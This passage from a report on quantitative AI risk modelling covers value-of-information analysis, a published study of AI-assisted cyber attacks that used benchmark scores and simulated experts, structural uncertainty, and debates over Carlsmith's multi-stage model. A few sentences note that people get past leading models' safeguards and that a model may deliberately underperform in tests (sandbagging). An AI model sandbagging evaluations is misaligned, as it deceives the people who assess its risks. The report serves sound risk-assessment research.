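with d₁ = [ln(M/L) + σᵢ²/2] / σᵢ and d₂ = d₁ − σᵢ. Using the σ of the final result, 2.02, gives the value of learning everything.

| Learned before deciding (illustrative) | Expected gain, in catastrophes per year | Chance that it changes the decision |
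|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 19% |
| Safeguards | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 23% |
| Success | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 22% |
| Containment | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 23% |
| All four | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 13% |

Unlike a share of variance, these gains can be interpreted on their own. If a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, learning the safeguards' true failure rate is worth about $190 million a year, which the developer can compare with the price of a red-team exercise.

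The chance that learning about an input would change the decision is a poor substitute for the gain from learning about it. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) offers that chance as an alternative measure, but in the example it ranks containment first and attempts last. Learning about containment would often change the decision, but usually with little benefit, while learning about attempts would change it less often but prevent much larger losses.

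The gains from learning each input separately add up to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, more than the 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ from learning them all together, because learning any one of several inputs could reveal the same mistake. Straub and colleagues note that the sum can also be smaller. If the developer would accept one catastrophe in 100 years, the separate gains add up to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, while learning everything is worth 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, because no single input is likely to show that the risk is too high, but several together might. At this limit, attempts would also be worth about 1,700 times as much as containment, compared with 2.6 times at the original limit.

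### When the value ranking differs from the variance ranking

For the choice between proceeding and stopping, the four inputs rank in the same order by value of information as by variance. The two rankings always match when the result is a product of independent lognormal inputs and the options are to accept all of the risk or none of it. With other options, the order by value of information can be completely different.

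Suppose the developer will deploy regardless, and is choosing between the current safeguards and an equally priced alternative with a known failure rate of 8%. The current safeguards have a mean failure rate of 7.1%, so the developer would keep them. Learning their true failure rate before choosing would reduce expected catastrophes by 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, because there is a 29% chance that the rate exceeds 8%, in which case the developer would switch. Learning the number of attempts would bring no reduction, even though that input accounts for the largest share of the variance on every scale, because more attempts increase the risk under both options in the same proportion and so never change which is better.

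Straub and colleagues describe a case in which a variance analysis would miss the most valuable input. Their worked example is a choice among three flood defences or similar systems, with expected costs, including damage, of €18.3 million, €15.8 million and €17.1 million. The second is the best choice on present knowledge. Learning the capacity of the first system is worth the most, €459,000, because that system is the cheapest to build and might turn out to be strong enough. Learning the capacity of the second is worth only €81,000. A variance analysis of the second system would give the first system's capacity an index of zero, because the damage under the second system doesn't depend on it.

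Straub and colleagues also rank only the uncertainties that research could reduce. In their example, knowing the highest future load on the system would be worth €1.9 million, more than knowing any other input, but they leave this aleatory uncertainty out of the ranking because nobody can learn the load in advance. An AI risk model that simulates individual attacks should likewise leave the role of chance in each attempt out of its ranking.

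The first-order Sobol index measures exactly how much an input matters for one kind of decision. Straub and colleagues show that it equals the value of learning an input, as a share of the value of learning all of them, when the decision maker has to choose a number as close as possible to the result and incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the error. Someone who publishes a single risk estimate faces roughly this decision, but few decisions about AI systems are like it. For example, a developer choosing whether to deploy loses nothing by mistaking a very low risk for a low one if it would deploy in either case.

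Estimating the value of information takes little extra computation if the simulation has stored its rows. For each option, the analyst fits a smooth curve to the option's value against the input of interest. In each row, the analyst picks the option whose curve is highest at that row's input. The estimate is the gain over always choosing the original option, averaged across all rows. Straub and colleagues used 100,000 rows and recommend taking the gain from the simulated values instead of the curves, so that errors in the curves affect only the choice. In a heavy-tailed model, the average still depends on a few extreme rows, but much less than a variance does, because the average does not square them.

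Research seldom reveals an input exactly, but we can still estimate its worth using the value of sample information, which *Value of Information* (2017) defines as the expected gain from collecting a particular set of data. A red-team exercise that removed half the variance of the log of the safeguards' failure rate would be worth 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ in the original choice between proceeding and stopping, or 59% of the value of learning the rate exactly. A study of attackers would be worth as much if it removed only 18% of the corresponding variance for attempts. The developer should therefore compare how much each project would cost and how much it could realistically reveal, since even a weak study of a very uncertain input can be worth more than a good study of a better-known one.

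## A published analysis of nine AI-assisted cyber attacks

The fullest public example of these methods is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which SaferAI published in December 2025. It estimates how much AI adds to the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyber attack. It measures harm only in US dollars, so it does not estimate the chance of extinction or mass death.

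### Scenarios and factors

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The attackers range from hobbyists (level 1) to the most capable state agencies (level 5), on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in a separate method paper, and the cyber study models nine of them. The team kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably, so a finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine cannot be generalised to all cyber attacks.

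Every scenario uses the same formula:

damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × P(success) × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at up to fourteen steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers try to achieve during an attack. The team included a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Some steps can be done by several methods, which the model combines in one of three ways. Suppose two methods each work 30% of the time, independently of each other. If the attacker needs both, the step succeeds 9% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 51% of the time. If the attacker must commit to one, it succeeds 30% of the time.

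Experts estimate the probability of each step given only that the previous step succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this gives the same overall probability as conditioning on all the earlier steps. That is true if the experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the attack has succeeded at every step so far. An expert who considers the previous step in isolation will estimate a different conditional probability.

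The baseline describes attackers who have no AI, or AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. Its numbers come from government agencies, security companies, news reports and case studies, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, but they had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. He also did not fully correct some of them. He suggested about 60% for a probability they had raised from 50% to 85%, and said only that the estimates felt "a little high" for one they had raised from 70% to 90%.

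### From benchmark scores to inputs

There are no data that directly connect an AI model's test scores to the number of successful attacks, so the team asked experts to estimate the relationship. The team considered two dozen cyber security benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition tasks, which the study ranks by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them.

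The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and assigned each input to one benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to estimate what the input would be for attackers with full access to an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could solve. In the method paper, solving a task means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The ransomware scenario for small companies has ten inputs, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons.

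To limit the work, the team did not ask how AI would change any probability that was already at least 85%. Such a probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.18, but these factors multiply across the steps of an attack. If an attack had five steps at 85% each and AI made all five certain, the overall chance of success would rise by a factor of 2.25, and the model would show no change.

The results compare the baseline with two levels of AI. "State of the art" refers to AI as of October 2025 and combines the scores of two systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of Cybench, and an OpenAI coding agent completed 12.5% of BountyBench. "Saturated" refers to a hypothetical model that can solve the hardest task in each benchmark.

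### Nine people and five simulated experts

The team approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) leading the discussion between the two rounds. The process takes weeks or months of part-time work, so these experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies.

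For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate AI's effect, prompting it to answer as five experts, each with a detailed professional profile. The team collected only one round of estimates because a second round had not noticeably improved them in early trials. One human expert then checked all of these estimates for implausible values.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The team also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. The rank correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8,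 so some experts who disagreed with their colleagues were much more confident than others. This check can't establish who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The model multiplies three quantities, so a shortfall of 70% in all three would reduce the estimated damage by a factor of 37 even if every probability matched. In the actual results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Agreement on the probabilities is therefore weak evidence that simulated experts can replace human ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that results based on simulated experts may be systematically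 too low.

The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one, which was a logical mistake because the prompt said that the AI model could solve all the easier tasks too. The team suggests that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant each task looked, or that the difficulty ranking may be wrong. The human experts may have avoided the mistake because they saw all the tasks together.

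### The computation

The simulation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The two benchmark scores are at the top, and the inputs that depend on them are below. Each run proceeds as follows:

1. Set the benchmark scores to the level of AI under study.
2. Choose one expert at random.
3. Draw a value for every input from that expert's distributions.
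4. Combine the steps into a probability of success, and multiply by the three quantities.

Without an inner loop, the result is a distribution over expected annual damage, and does not show how much the damage would vary from year to year.

The team fitted a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity. They used a computer to find the PERT limits that best matched each expert's stated range, which avoided the mistake of treating that range as the absolute limits. But a PERT is too rigid to represent uncertainty that spans several factors of ten. It would poorly represent the number of attempts in the four-stage example, whose numbers are all illustrative. That number has a lognormal distribution with a mode of 0.14 a year and a 95th percentile of 10.

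| Attempts per year (illustrative) | Lognormal | PERT with the same mode and 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 2.9 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Maximum | none | 22 |

The PERT nearly triples the median and excludes every value above 22, although about a fifth of the lognormal's mean comes from such values. Murray and colleagues list the lognormal as a possible replacement for the PERT when modeling quantities, but they chose one family of distributions to keep the method simple.

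For the same reason, they left out the "leak" term that such networks normally include for unmodelled routes. For example, if the modelled routes succeed 5% of the time and the leak is 2%, the total chance of success is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. Setting the leak to zero means assuming that attackers have no other way to succeed, which the team does not claim.

### What the models show

The table compares October 2025 AI with the baseline.

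| Attack | Attacker level | Expected yearly damage | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Rises most | Rises |
| Data theft | 2 | Rises | Does not rise |
| Stealing and selling passwords | 2 | Rises | Rises |
| Denial of service | 3 | Rises | Rises |
| Ransomware, small companies | 3 | Rises | Rises |
| Ransomware, large companies | 3 | Falls | Rises |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Rises | Rises |
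| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Rises | Rises |
| Espionage | 5 | Falls | Does not rise |

The expected damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios, and it is higher still with AI that saturates the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. The number of attacks rises most for phishing and data theft, which probably explains why the expected damage from data theft rises even though each attack is no more likely to succeed.

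The large increase for phishing is one of the less well-supported results. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer it from technical hacking tasks. Their reasons for the increase (AI can write personalised emails and collect information about victims) are plausible but depend little on the benchmark scores.

The team also looked for signs that AI lets attackers move on to larger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, since the number of attackers grew for small companies and hardly changed for large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more at large sites than at small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less at large sites.

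In almost every scenario, the distribution of expected damage widens as the AI gets more capable. This makes sense because experts can observe what existing models do but have to guess what a stronger one would change. In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts covered, the upper tails of the human experts' distributions grew heavier with each higher level of AI. Their mean was above the 75th percentile, as in the four-stage example. The upper tails of the simulated experts' distributions did not grow steadily heavier, and those distributions were narrowest for October 2025 AI.

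The team computed Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far learning one factor would shift the distribution of the result, to find which factor contributes most to the uncertainty. No factor stood out in any scenario. The sampling method may be part of the reason. When each run takes all its inputs from one expert, learning any input helps identify the expert and therefore the other inputs. For example, one of the two hypothetical experts in the simulation section gives twice the illustrative median for every input, and the other gives half of it. Learning any single input would identify the expert and determine the result, so all four inputs would have a delta of 0.5. Computing delta separately for each expert would show how much of the similarity between the factors' deltas comes from the sampling.

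### Shapley values for a change in risk

Murray and colleagues also report Shapley values. These divide up the difference in risk between the baseline and a world with AI, whereas the Shapley effects described earlier divide up the variance.

They start with every factor at its baseline mean B and switch the factors one at a time to their means with AI, U. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the logarithm of the risk when it switches, over all possible orders. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so switching factor i always adds the same amount,

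ln Uᵢ − ln Bᵢ = ln(Uᵢ/Bᵢ)

whichever factors have already switched. The averaging changes nothing, and the Shapley value is simply the log of the factor's own ratio.

Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts in the illustrative four-stage example, quadruples the chance of success and leaves the other two inputs unchanged. The risk then rises eightfold. On a log scale, the number of attempts accounts for ln 2/ln 8, or 33%, of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for ln 4/ln 8, or 67%.

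| Illustrative example | Attempts | Safeguards | Success | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the change due to AI | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Share of the variance of the log frequency | 48% | 17% | 24% | 11% |

The first row is a poor guide to what a developer should research, because it gives the safeguards no weight even though nobody knows how well they work. It is also a poor guide to what to fix, because halving the chance that the response fails would halve the risk, even though AI has not changed that input.

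In the study, none of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario, and the number of attempts per actor was not the main driver in any. According to the simulated experts, attackers who tried more often would risk attracting the police or run short of infrastructure.

The published percentages can mislead in two other ways. The team divides each factor's log ratio by the sum of the absolute values of all the log ratios, which hides the size of the change. If AI affects only the number of actors, that factor gets 100% whether the number rises by 1% or is multiplied by 50. Factors can also get large percentages when the overall risk has not changed. If AI doubles the number of actors but halves the damage per attack, the two factors get +50% and −50%.

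The other reason is that the calculation multiplies the means of the factors. As the simulation section showed, this understates the mean risk when some experts are pessimistic about everything and others are optimistic about everything. The percentages therefore leave out any part of the increase that comes from an expert giving high values for several factors at once.

### Why AI seems to reduce the risk in two scenarios

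In the models, October 2025 AI reduces the expected damage from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think two factors together explain this reduction.

One explanation, given by the simulated experts, is that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they mainly lowered the size of the ransom, so the damage could fall even though the chance of success rose. For espionage, they lowered all four factors slightly, and these small reductions multiplied into a larger one.

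Such friction seems unlikely to keep the risk below the baseline for long. An attacker who finds an AI tool unhelpful can stop using it, and the simulated experts acknowledged that a state agency could limit the problem. The instructions may also have encouraged this answer. The prompt in the method paper instructs the simulated expert to "account for real-world friction" and to consider possible decreases due to AI errors. If the cyber study used similar wording, the friction is partly an assumption built into the prompt.

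The other explanation is statistical. The baseline ranges were often wide and skewed, and the simulated experts, who had seen them, tended to answer with much narrower and more symmetric ones. Narrowing a skewed distribution lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same or rises. In an invented example, the number of criminal groups has a baseline mode of 100, and the fitted PERT runs from 10 to 1,000. Its mean is

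(10 + 4 × 100 + 1,000)/6 = 235

A simulated expert thinks that AI would attract 20% more groups and raises the mode to 120, but gives a range for which the PERT runs from 70 to 170. The new mean is

(70 + 4 × 120 + 170)/6 = 120

The model would report that AI has nearly halved the number of groups, when the expert believes that it has increased.

The same error probably affects the other seven scenarios, but larger increases elsewhere hide it. In three of them (data theft, stolen passwords and denial of service), at least one factor appears to fall with October 2025 AI, and Murray and colleagues attribute this to the same causes. The true increases may therefore be larger than the reported ones. The error also distorts comparisons between scenarios, because its size depends on how skewed each baseline was.

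SaferAI's researchers built the baseline from data, while the simulated experts estimated the values for AI-assisted attacks, so the ratio between the two includes any difference in how the researchers and the experts express uncertainty. It would be better to ask the experts by what factor the AI model would change the number of groups. The simulation could then multiply each baseline draw by a draw from the distribution for that factor. In the example, a factor of 1.2 would raise the mean from 235 to 282 and keep the baseline's long tail.

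An analyst with only the published results can instead compare the estimates for October 2025 AI and saturated AI. Both come from the same experts, so this comparison largely avoids the mismatch with the baseline.

### Limits and use

Murray and colleagues discuss the limits of their study at length. Their simulation leaves out the likely correlation, mentioned earlier, between the number of attackers and their chance of success. They also keep defences at the baseline level, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be reasonable over a year or two, but in the future that the saturated scenario describes, defenders would also have better AI.

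The model may also leave out much of the damage from rare, very large attacks. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, and people find it hard to account for extreme events when estimating an average. Suppose 999 attacks out of 1,000 cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, but an expert who thinks of typical attacks will answer about $100,000. The team recommends modelling very large attacks separately.

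In its risk models, the team assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because people can still get past the safeguards of leading AI models. As safeguards improve, the team would include the probability that an attacker gets access as a multiplier. That probability should apply only to the uplift, since attackers who don't get access can still attack without the AI.

Errors in the benchmark scores would affect all nine scenarios at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly in tests (known as sandbagging), every estimate will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such underperformance would matter more than any other input if the network included it.

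The nine results also do not add up to the total damage from cyber crime, because each scenario is narrow and many attacks fit none of them. Some scenarios overlap, because thieves sell stolen passwords to ransomware groups. The team estimated the damage from those ransomware attacks only roughly and suggests linking the two models in future.

For these reasons, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results can still help people set priorities, but the problem with the baseline makes the ranking of the nine scenarios too uncertain even for that. The study is more useful as a worked example, because it includes enough detail for others to find such problems.

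Its predictions are also testable. According to the method paper, one of the ransomware models predicts that attacks per actor will rise substantially once AI saturates BountyBench. Companies that track cyber crime should be able to notice the rise. If BountyBench saturates and they see no such rise, the experts' estimates for attacks per actor were probably too high. A rise would be weaker evidence for the model, because criminal methods are changing at the same time as AI, so the rise could have other causes.

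## When the structure of the model is uncertain

The cyber attack models have no term for routes that the team left out, so they would show no damage from such a route however wide the experts' ranges were. This is true of every multi-stage model, because a simulation varies only the inputs it has. In the four-stage example, whose numbers are all illustrative, every attacker has to get past the developer's safeguards. If research proved that each input equals its median, the simulation would give one catastrophe in 10,000 years, with no spread. But if attackers in fact used an open-weight AI model with no working safeguards, the true frequency would be 20 times higher.

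### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. A reader might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the report, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. That reader should put the risk at just over one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the report's own figure would hardly change the answer.

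The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many seriously flawed papers are also never retracted.

The flaw may be in the background theory, in the model or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is the closest parallel to a missing path. Its designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Better measurements of the reactions they did include would not have revealed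 the omission.

Small chances of error add up quickly in a long argument. A 1999 analysis put the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the published bound. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected bound was 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so in this case the flaw had not hidden a larger risk.

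*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. No single argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. CERN's safety case was stronger than the number suggests because it used several arguments. One was that any black holes would decay almost at once. Another was that if they were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument would still hold if the first were flawed.

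Doubt about an argument can raise or lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that almost any alternative to an estimate of one in a billion is higher. Estimates of AI risk are rarely that low, so doubt about Carlsmith's 5% could move it either way. In the four-stage example, the reader's two chances of 1 in 1,000 would raise the mean by only about 0.03%. The formula still matters for AI because a serious structural flaw is much more likely than 1 in 1,000. Nobody has yet tested one of these models against a record of catastrophes, and the analysts who build them disagree about which stages to include.

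### A small weight on a worse model

The example has a mean of 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year. If attackers never met the safeguards, that factor would drop out and the mean would be about 0.011. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the alternative model have a mean of 0.01 and the same spread as the original. An analyst who gives the original model a weight of 90% and the alternative 10% gets

0.9 × 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.7 × 10⁻³ catastrophes a year

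The alternative accounts for 59% of the new mean. The mean has more than doubled and now exceeds the limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 years used in the earlier sections, while the median has risen only from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The analyst could treat the choice of model as a fifth input, a switch that multiplies the frequency by 13 in 10% of the runs. The switch adds 0.9 × 0.1 × (ln 13)², or 0.59, to the log variance of 4.07.

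| Input (illustrative) | Share of the log variance |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 42% |
| Success | 21% |
| Safeguards | 15% |
| Choice of model | 13% |
| Containment | 10% |

The choice of model ranks fourth out of five by share of log variance, although it accounts for most of the expected harm. Log variance measures how widely the results are spread, and an alternative that applies in one run out of ten adds little to that spread. A less likely but more dangerous alternative, with a weight of 1% and a mean of 0.1, would rank even lower, supplying 57% of the overall mean but 5% of the log variance. Sobol indices for the frequency itself are hardly clearer. With the original 10% weight, the choice of model has a first-order index of 1% and a total effect of 73%.

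An analyst who used the variance table to choose research projects would study attackers first and might never check whether those attackers encounter the safeguards. It is therefore better to leave structural alternatives out of the variance ranking and report what each one contributes to the mean. Even then, the report covers only the alternatives that someone has thought of, and any path left out of the model has a sensitivity index of zero.

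### Reporting or averaging rival models

The simplest way to handle rival models is to report their results side by side. In the example, one model gives 7.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the limit of 1.0 × 10⁻³, and the other gives 0.01, which is above it. This is honest, but the decision maker must then choose between the models, and someone who wants to deploy will find reasons to prefer the one with the lower result.

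Averaging over models makes their weights explicit. The statistician David Draper argued in 1995 that analysts who pick one model and ignore their uncertainty about the choice will be overconfident, and he recommended averaging over the plausible models instead. In a Bayesian average, each model's weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. This works well with plenty of data, but for catastrophes the data are years in which none occurred. Over ten years, the original model in the example gives a 99.3% chance of no catastrophe and the alternative gives 93.9%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore lower the alternative's weight only from 10% to 9.5%, or from 30% to about 29%, so the weights come almost entirely from judgement.

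Seismic hazard analysts organise such judgements in a logic tree. Each fork is a question about the model's structure, such as which equation best describes how shaking fades with distance, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. Choosing one branch at every fork specifies a complete model, whose weight is the product of its branches' weights. The tree for the four-stage example could have two forks. The first is whether attackers encounter the safeguards, with a 90% weight on yes. The second is whether the experts' errors are independent or have a correlation of 0.3, with equal weights.

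| Attackers meet the safeguards (illustrative) | Correlation | Weight | Mean per year | Share of overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 45% | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7% |
| Yes | 0.3 | 45% | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 34% |
| No | 0 | 5% | 0.01 | 9% |
| No | 0.3 | 5% | 0.052 | 50% |

The overall mean is 5.3 × 10⁻³, and half of it comes from a branch with a weight of 5%. Halving that weight would change that mean more than most improvements to the inputs would, and few experts could say why the weight should be 5% rather than 2.5%. Logic trees also require the branches at each fork to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility, a requirement that real models rarely meet. If three of the four branches at a fork are variants of one theory, that theory is counted three times.

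An analyst who can't defend a weight of 10% can use imprecise probabilities and give a range instead. If the weight on the alternative is anywhere from 1% to 30%, the mean in the example lies between 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. That range includes the limit, so it doesn't settle the decision. But the analyst can calculate that the decision changes at a weight of 2.5%. A panel that can't agree on whether the weight is 5% or 30% may still agree that it is above 2.5%, and then the developer should not deploy without better safeguards or evidence.

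### Paths that nobody has modelled

Another option is to add a term for everything the model leaves out, like the scenario called "other" that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for reactors. The total frequency is then the modelled frequency plus the frequency of "other". The frequency of "other" is hard to estimate because people give too little probability to a category whose contents aren't listed, as the experiment about a car that wouldn't start showed.

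The record of smaller incidents is one source of evidence about how often failures follow paths the model omits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer modelled the ways its safeguards could fail, and that 8 of the next 10 failures followed a modelled path. If catastrophes follow unmodelled paths as often as small failures do, the analyst should divide the modelled frequency by 0.8, which raises the example's mean from 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁴. Counting unmodelled failures is better than guessing how common they are, but the assumption that catastrophes follow the same pattern is doubtful, because developers have practice at preventing common failures and none at preventing catastrophes.

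The US nuclear regulator's guidance, NUREG-1855, does not use most of these numbers. It separates uncertainty about parameters, models and completeness. For a doubtful modelling assumption, the analyst reruns the risk model with a reasonable alternative and checks whether the decision changes. For a known omission, the analyst can extend the model, show with a bounding calculation that the omission is too small to matter, or restrict the decision to what the model covers. For unknown omissions, the regulator relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection and monitoring the plant afterwards.

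An AI developer could adopt this procedure now. In the example, the rerun without the safeguards factor would exceed the limit, so the developer should find out how many attackers use open-weight models. But the guidance was written for an industry that has standard models for many reactor processes, so an analyst usually knows what a reasonable alternative is. AI risk has no such standards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the use of several risk models together as an open question in the field. The paper also notes that classical methods assume analysts can specify in advance how a system may fail, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI system.

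### How far analysts diverge

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report all considered the same six premises, but their highest and lowest risk estimates differed by roughly six orders of magnitude. Their median estimate was 9.15%, according to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The distribution that MTAIR's modellers fitted to the answers implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%.

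These reviewers all estimated inputs for the same model structure, so the comparison mostly measures disagreement about inputs. Analysts who each built their own model could easily differ more. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem, and the MTAIR model has no result for them. The fitted distribution therefore leaves out some of the reviewers who disagreed most about structure.

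MTAIR's modellers also tried to represent this kind of doubt. They had often met the objection that an argument has no specific flaw but is abstract, has many steps, and belongs to a class of arguments that often go wrong. Their program therefore lets the user combine the Carlsmith model with "outside views", which rely on broad comparisons instead of a chain of causes. One is that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence and could lose that position to something more intelligent. The user rates how strongly each outside view supports catastrophe, from 0 to 1, and sets its weight. The outside views have a total weight of 1, so giving the Carlsmith model a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much as all of them combined.

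Suppose a user gets 5% from the Carlsmith model and 30% from the outside views. A linear average is about 11% with weights of 3 and 1, and 17.5% with equal weights. The program makes it easy to see when two people disagree about the weights rather than the premises, but it can't determine who is right. The views also share assumptions, and the modellers warn against counting how many arguments support a conclusion. Someone who accepts the comparison with other species has probably already used it to estimate Carlsmith's premises, so averaging would count it twice.

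### Does a long chain understate the risk?

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common way of reaching a low probability, in which someone divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies. One of his examples is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

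The charge has three parts. The first two are that people fail to imagine the earlier stages have come true when they estimate the later ones, and that they avoid very high probabilities. Carlsmith gave both among his reasons for distrusting the product of his own estimates. These errors compound across stages, so if six stages each have a true probability of 90% and a cautious expert says 80% for each, the product is 26% instead of 53%. The third part is that the outcome may not need all the stages, because there are other ways to reach it.

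Defenders of the method reply that if the conditional probabilities are right, multiplying them gives the exact answer, however many stages there are. A direct guess is not obviously safer either, for the reason Carlsmith gave. An analyst can measure part of the effect of splitting the estimate into stages by also asking the same experts for the overall probability. In Froolow's first survey, the product of the average answers was 18.7% and the average direct answer was 23.2%. The product is lower, as we would expect if Yudkowsky is right, but the gap is far too small to explain why some people estimate 1% and others 50%. We cannot tell from the survey which figure is closer to the truth.

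The objection that a multi-stage model omits other paths to catastrophe is harder to answer, because better conditional probabilities do not add the missing paths. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay on the same question as Carlsmith's model, proposes a partly disjunctive model that estimates several categories of catastrophe separately, estimates the chance of recovering from each, and then combines the results. The essay concludes that existential catastrophes with and without a loss of control over AI have comparable probabilities. A model in which every path passes through loss of control would omit the catastrophes that happen without it.

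### Adding time to Carlsmith's model

Structural changes can also lower an estimate. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow claimed that the result held "given certain structural assumptions about AI Risk". Froolow changed one of those assumptions in a second essay, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. Carlsmith's model estimates whether a series of events will happen, but not when. Froolow turned it into a race between an out-of-control AI, a solution to the alignment problem, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. In this version, an AI catastrophe happens only if the out-of-control AI comes first.

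The dates came from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Their median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. A model that used only the medians would always put the catastrophe first. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment to come first, and a simulation that draws dates from individual answers includes those cases. Froolow held the probability of each step at its mean so that only the structure would change, and the risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

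This is a large effect for one assumption, and it supports Froolow's complaint that researchers spend too much effort on inputs and too little on structure. However, the estimate could only fall, because every change added something else that could happen before the AI catastrophe and none added a new route to it. Some of the probability also moved to other disasters, so the chance of a good outcome rose by less than the chance of an AI catastrophe fell.

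The model may also count some successes twice. Respondents who were asked how likely people are to deploy misaligned systems may have given a lower answer because someone might solve alignment first, and the race then subtracts that possibility again. Froolow lists other weaknesses, including that the model treats alignment as a single event that removes the whole risk. He does not claim that the new model is better for every purpose, but it is better suited to questions about timing. In the simulation, inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. Carlsmith's original structure could not produce a result of that kind.

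### Survival stories

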